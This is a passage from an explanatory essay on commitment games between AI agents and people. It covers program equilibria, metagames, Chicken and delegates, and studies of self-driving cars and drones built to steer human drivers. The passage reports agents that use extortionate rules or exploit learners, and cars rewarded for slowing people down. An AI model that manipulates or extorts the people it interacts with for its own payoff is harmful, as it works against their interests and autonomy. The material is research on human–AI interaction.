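The first human always prefers Right, so the agent's best choice is Bottom, which gives it 0.1. The second human prefers Left against Top and Right against Bottom. If the agent commits to playing each action half the time, this human is indifferent between Left and Right, and the agent gets 0.5 if they pick Left.

But the second human can imitate the first by always playing Right. An agent that does well against the first human has to play Bottom in nearly every round. Right is the second human's best response to Bottom, so they have no regrets. The second human gets about 1 per round instead of 0.5, while the agent gets 0.1.

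The agent could play Top occasionally to see how the human responds. A human using a no-regret algorithm can ignore these experiments if their share of rounds shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer. If the agent plays Top more often than that, the human in the proof switches to an ordinary learning algorithm, so their no-regret guarantee still holds. But an agent that experiments this much does badly against the first human.

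In the proof, the human's algorithm is chosen after the agent's, so the result shows that no method always works for the agent, but not that ordinary people hide their preferences in this way. The agent fails only because it doesn't know the payoffs. If it did, it could steer either human.

Zhang and colleagues then show that the agent needs only a good estimate of the human's best response to each mixture, not the human's exact payoffs. With that estimate, the agent can commit to a mixture that makes the response it wants the human's best option by a clear margin. If the estimate is accurate enough and comes early enough, the agent's average payoff approaches the value of the best commitment. This requires that at least one mixture make the desired response strictly better for the human than any other.

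Zhang and colleagues give two cases in which the agent can get such an estimate. In one, the human has two actions and always shifts towards whichever would have done better against the agent's last mixture. The agent learns from each shift which action was better, so it can find the point of indifference by repeatedly halving the range of possible probabilities. Ten halvings locate it to within a thousandth. They leave open whether a similar method works when the human has more than two actions.

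In the other case, the human can have any number of actions but learns by mirror ascent, a standard family of algorithms that adjust the probability of each action step by step. The agent knows the formula and the step sizes, so it can play each of its own actions repeatedly and work out the human's relative payoffs from how much those probabilities change. Random noise in the adjustments makes this slower but still possible.

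Both methods rely on seeing the human's probabilities. With a real person, the agent usually sees only one move per round, so it would need many more rounds to detect a small shift. In Chasnov and colleagues' experiments, the agent had much more information because the cursor continuously showed how people responded to each rule.

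## When the human chooses a rule too

Suppose the agent commits to doing whatever the human does, and the human commits to doing the opposite of whatever the agent does. If the human cooperates, the agent cooperates too, and the human's rule then requires defection. If the human defects, the agent also defects, and the human's rule requires cooperation. No pair of actions fits both rules. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) give this example in *A commitment folk theorem*. They add that if both players commit to matching each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the rules, so the rules don't determine the outcome. They also imagine two shops that each promise to undercut any competitor by $50, and no two prices can satisfy both promises.

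Earlier, only the agent had a rule, while the human picked an action, so rules could not conflict. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) studies games in which both players choose functions of each other's actions. A theory of such games has to specify what happens when the functions conflict.

### Rules about rules

In 1971, the game theorist Nigel Howard avoided the contradiction by putting the choices in order. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the human's action comes at the bottom. The agent chooses among its four rules for answering that action. The human chooses a plan that gives an action for each of the agent's four rules, and there are $2^4 = 16$ such plans. Each choice depends only on choices lower in the order, so every combination of a rule and a plan leads to exactly one outcome. Howard called a game built this way a metagame.

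The table shows what the agent would get from each rule against four of the sixteen plans, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Human's plan | Always cooperate | Always defect | Match the human | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect against every rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperate only with the matching rule | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperate with any rule that returns cooperation | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
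| Cooperate with every rule | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Suppose the agent matches and the human cooperates only with the matching rule. The agent gets 3, and every other rule would give it less. The human also gets 3, and no other plan does better against a matching agent. These two strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, even though both players choose at the same time and play only once.

If the human had no plans, the agent would gain by switching from matching to "always defect". With those plans, switching also changes the human's action from cooperation to defection, so the agent would get a payoff of 1.

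Of the 64 combinations of a rule and a plan, three are equilibria. In two of them, the agent matches, the human uses one of the two plans in the middle rows, and both cooperate. In the third, both players defect no matter what. But a human who defects against every rule would miss out on 2 points if the agent matched. The only plan that is best against all four rules is to cooperate only with the matching rule, and the agent's best response to that plan is to match.

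### Programs that read each other

Kalai and colleagues suggest that Howard's model found few applications because it was so complex. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a simpler arrangement in which each player submits a program. Each program receives the other's source code and produces either an action or a probability for each possible action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs that are best responses to each other.

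*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes Tennenholtz's solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both submit this program, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. The program checks the other's text, not its action, so it doesn't have to wait for an action that depends on its own.

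The check is also the program's weakness, because a single extra space in the human's program makes both programs defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run the opposing program to see what it does. Two programs that behave alike then get the same treatment, even if their code differs.

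If each program starts by running the other, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld has the program cooperate outright with a small probability and otherwise copy what the other program does against it. With a probability of 1%, a chain of programs running each other stops after about 100 steps on average. Two such programs always cooperate, because the chain ends in cooperation and every earlier step copies it. Even the contradictory pair from the start of this section then has an outcome. Let $x$ be the probability that the matching program cooperates against a program that runs it and does the opposite. Then

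$$x = 0.01 + 0.99\,(1 - x),$$

which gives $x \approx 0.503$, so both programs cooperate about half the time.

Programs that randomise separately can't reach every outcome the players might want. In another game from Kalai and colleagues, each player either fights or gives way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0, and if both give way, each gets 0. A fair arrangement would be to toss a coin to decide who gives way, for an average of 5 each. But if each program fights with probability $p$ independently of the other, each player averages

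$$2p^2 + 10p(1-p) = 10p - 8p^2,$$

which is never more than 3.125.

The players can reach 5 by producing the coin toss together. Each submits the number 1 or 2, along with an instruction that the agent fights alone if the numbers match and the human fights alone if they differ. As long as one player picks a number at random, the other can't change the odds. Both players fight if their instructions differ, so a player who submits a different instruction gets at most 2.

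Kalai and colleagues extend this method to every two-player game with finitely many actions. They call anything that chooses an action on a player's behalf a commitment device. They assume that each device gives a definite action against every device the other player might choose, and that both players are free to play without one. They prove that a single set of devices can then produce, in equilibrium, any average of the game's outcomes that gives both players at least their security levels. A player's security level is the payoff they can guarantee by randomising when the other player can't see the result. The name "folk theorem" comes from a similar result about repeated games, which allows the same payoffs.

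In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the possible equilibria include mutual cooperation and mutual defection. They also include the limit of single-round extortion, which gives the agent $13/3$ and the human 1, and the same outcome with the payoffs swapped.

The theorem doesn't predict which of these the players will reach. If the agent's device accepts only terms that favour the agent and the human's accepts only terms that favour the human, the terms don't match and both players defect. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an office full of possible contracts. The sale goes through only if both sign the same one, which is hard to imagine unless they talk beforehand. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium when both players use devices. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) includes a proof that two programs that ignore each other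 and play a Nash equilibrium of the original game are in program equilibrium.

Both players must also reveal their devices. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that this may be impractical when it means disclosing a model's source code, and that the players' devices may be incompatible.

### When commitments collide

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) gives these payoffs, with the agent's listed first here.

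| | Human swerves | Human goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Agent goes straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the agent commits to going straight and the human knows it, the human's best response is to swerve. The agent then gets 4 and the human gets 2. If the human commits first, these payoffs are reversed. If both commit to going straight before learning of the other's commitment, they crash and each gets 1, the lowest payoff in the game. Committing first therefore gives a player the advantage only if the other player learns of it before committing too.

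Suppose both players can each commit once, at the same moment. If only one does, the other sees this and swerves. If neither does, they play the ordinary game, in which the symmetric equilibrium is for each to go straight half the time, with an average payoff of 2.5. Let $x$ be the probability that the other player commits. Committing gives an average payoff of $4 - 3x$, and not committing gives $2x + 2.5(1-x)$. These are equal at $x = 0.6$, so in the symmetric equilibrium each player commits 60% of the time. They crash in 40% of encounters, compared with 25% if nobody could commit, and each averages 2.2 instead of 2.5.

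Players commit less often when a crash is worse, but commitment still makes crashes more common. If the payoff for crashing is −10 instead of 1, each player commits only about 8% of the time. Crashes still happen in about 1.2% of encounters, twice the rate of about 0.6% without commitment.

These are unconditional commitments, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes as probably the easiest kind to make. If both players used the same program, one that swerves for an exact copy of itself and otherwise goes straight, each would get 3 in equilibrium. But if they write their programs separately and the texts differ slightly, both programs go straight.

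Commitments can collide in the quadratic game of Chasnov and colleagues too. The agent's best rule there is $m = \tfrac{5}{11}h$. A human who could commit to a rule first could use the same tangent method to aim for their own favourite outcome, $h = 0.1$ and $m = 0.7$. At that point, the agent's cost rises by 0.6 for each unit that $m$ rises and falls by 0.5 for each unit that $h$ rises. The human's rule therefore needs a slope of $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$:

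$$h = 0.1 + 1.2\,(m - 0.7).$$

The agent's best response to this rule is $m = 0.7$. The human's cost is then zero and the agent's is 0.185, so the human gains from leading just as the agent did.

The lines for the two players' rules meet at $h \approx -1.63$, beyond the edge of the screen. If both players keep to their rules, each move left by one leads the other to move left too, until the cursor stops at $-1$.

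| Who commits to a rule | Human's cost | Agent's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (Nash equilibrium) | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Only the agent | 0.096 | 0 |
| Only the human | 0 | 0.185 |
| Both | 0.49 | 0.65 |

Each rule was designed for an opponent who responds optimally. When both sides follow fixed rules, neither makes the adjustment the other relies on.

### Appointing a delegate

A person may find it hard to keep to a rule when the response it requires would lower their own payoff. They can instead give the decision to somebody else, or to a program, with instructions they can't withdraw. Schelling observed that a party can make a threat believable by giving responsibility for it to people known to be willing to carry it out.

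Suppose the human expects the agent to adopt the single-round extortionate rule, which returns cooperation only 34% of the time. Before the agent commits, the human appoints a delegate to play for them. The delegate will cooperate if the agent's rule always returns cooperation and defect otherwise. The extortionate rule would now give the agent 1, while the matching rule would give it 3. An agent that knows about the delegate chooses to match, and the human gets 3 instead of 1.02.

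The same method lets the human exploit the agent. The human could instruct the delegate to cooperate 34% of the time if the agent commits to always cooperating, and to defect against any other rule. If the agent makes that commitment, it gets 1.02 and the human gets 4.32. With any other rule, the agent gets at most 1.

Whether any of this works depends on when the agent commits. If the agent has already committed to the extortionate rule, a delegate who refuses to cooperate lowers the human's payoff by 0.02 without changing the rule. The human then has no better response than to cooperate, unless they care about lowering the agent's payoff or about what later agents will do.

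When both sides appoint delegates, each delegate can respond to the other's type. Kalai and colleagues describe a divorcing couple whose settlement is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everybody else. Either spouse can also go without a lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better if the other spouse does the same, because both then get 3 instead of 1. This works only if the lawyers can recognise each other's type.

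Economists disagree about whether delegation can affect a game when the delegate's instructions stay secret. According to Kalai and colleagues, Katz and Shapiro (1985) argued that unobserved delegation can't really change a game's equilibrium. Fershtman and Kalai (1993) argued that it can change payoffs drastically under a stricter definition of equilibrium, which also requires sensible behaviour in situations that don't arise.

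An AI delegate could read the agent's code and respond to it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests language models in games between programs that read each other's code, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here. Competing firms that both use pricing software already have simpler delegates.

### Drivers who stop giving way

People can also stop following without adopting an explicit rule. Researchers have studied this with self-driving cars, which often have to negotiate with human drivers over who goes first. In 2016, Sadigh and colleagues treated driving as a leader–follower game. The agent controlling the car planned its movements by predicting how a driver who knew the plan would best respond. It could then merge ahead of a driver because it expected them to slow down.

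Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested whether this still works when people meet the same car repeatedly. The agent earned rewards for slowing the human down and penalties for collisions. Real people earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding crashes. Each person had 12 encounters on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout, in simulated traffic.

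Online, 45 of the real participants watched the start of each encounter and then chose whether to yield or try to pass. They passed significantly more often in their last encounters than in their first, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded to begin with. Another 10 people drove with a steering wheel and pedals and got significantly farther by the end in all three settings. These drivers had practised without the agent until they scored at an expert level, so general improvement at driving is unlikely to explain the change.

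It is harder to say whether these people had begun to lead. A driver who goes ahead whatever the car does has in effect committed to an action, but one who has noticed that the car avoids collisions may just have found a better response to its actual behaviour. Sagheb and colleagues report that the online participants came to ignore the agent, while those at the wheel anticipated its moves and steered around them. The steering looks more like skilled following than leading.

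They also wrote a simulated driver that does change roles by an explicit rule. It starts as the follower. If the agent's car has merged ahead of it in more than three of the last six encounters, it starts to lead, expecting the car to respond to it. After a crash, it goes back to following. An agent that knew this rule could merge ahead in every second encounter and the driver would keep following. The rule would therefore limit how often the agent could merge ahead.

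Over 100 encounters with this simulated driver, an agent that allowed for the driver changing roles had fewer collisions and kept the driver at lower speeds than an agent that always expected the driver to be a follower. The comparison favours the more flexible agent, because its model included the same two roles that the researchers had programmed into the driver. The comparison doesn't show how often real people change roles, or after how many merges.

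In a further experiment, 11 people carried blocks across a room while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. One version of the drone always backed away when a person came within a fixed distance. People insisted on going first more often as they got used to it, although the increase in its reversing time was not statistically significant. Another version switched unpredictably between backing away early and late, and it spent significantly less time reversing. However, reversing time depends partly on the drone's settings, since a drone that waits longer before backing away may reverse less whatever people do.

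Finally, 20 real drivers had 60 encounters with each of three agents, half on a highway and half at an intersection. One agent always treated the driver as a follower, and another did the same but with random noise added to its movements. People learned to get around both. The third agent allowed for people's responses to change, and by the end it was still slowing them down on the highway and crossing ahead of them at the intersection. Drivers rated it the least predictable and said they had changed their behaviour most with it. The tests of driving performance appear to count each encounter as a separate observation, even though the same 20 people produced all of them, so they probably overstate how certain the result is.

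Unpredictability helped these agents because a human who wants to lead has to know how the agent will follow. If they can't tell when the drone will back away, walking straight at it becomes riskier. But an agent that hides its responses can no longer steer people with a rule they can learn.

### How far the reasoning can go

If the human chooses a plan for answering the agent's rules, the agent could choose a response to each of those plans, the human could respond to that, and so on. Chasnov and colleagues suggested that limited computing power might stop this regress.

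In Howard's construction, the options multiply quickly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, there are 2 actions, then 4 rules, then 16 plans. The agent has $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ ways to answer those plans with an action. At the next level, the number of options has 19,729 digits, so neither a person nor a computer could consider them one by one.

However, the extra levels add no new equilibrium outcomes in this game, even for players with unlimited computation. At every level, a player can choose to defect regardless of what the other does, which guarantees a payoff of at least 1. A player who cooperates alone gets 0, so that outcome can't be an equilibrium. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain, and both were already equilibria with 16 plans.

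The agent in Experiment 3 found its rule with almost no computing power. A person could have used a similar method by holding the cursor in one place for several trials, then in another, and comparing the results.

*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* assumes that payoffs shrink as a program takes longer to run, and still proves a folk theorem, so many equilibria remain. A limit on computation can therefore rule out some elaborate programs and still leave the players with the problem of agreeing on an equilibrium.

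The regress can also stop for reasons other than computation. In Experiment 2, each side kept adjusting to the other's latest rule, and play moved towards a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, where neither has a reason to adjust again. A binding commitment stops the regress sooner. Once the agent can't change its rule and the human knows this, the human gains nothing in that game by reasoning further about how the agent might respond to the human's plans.

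If computing limits decided how far each side could reason, the agent would probably have the advantage. Chasnov and colleagues note that human reasoning is limited, while machines benefit from steady growth in computing power and data. A person could make up some of the difference by using an AI delegate, but would then depend on the delegate's rule and on whether the agent learns of that rule in time.
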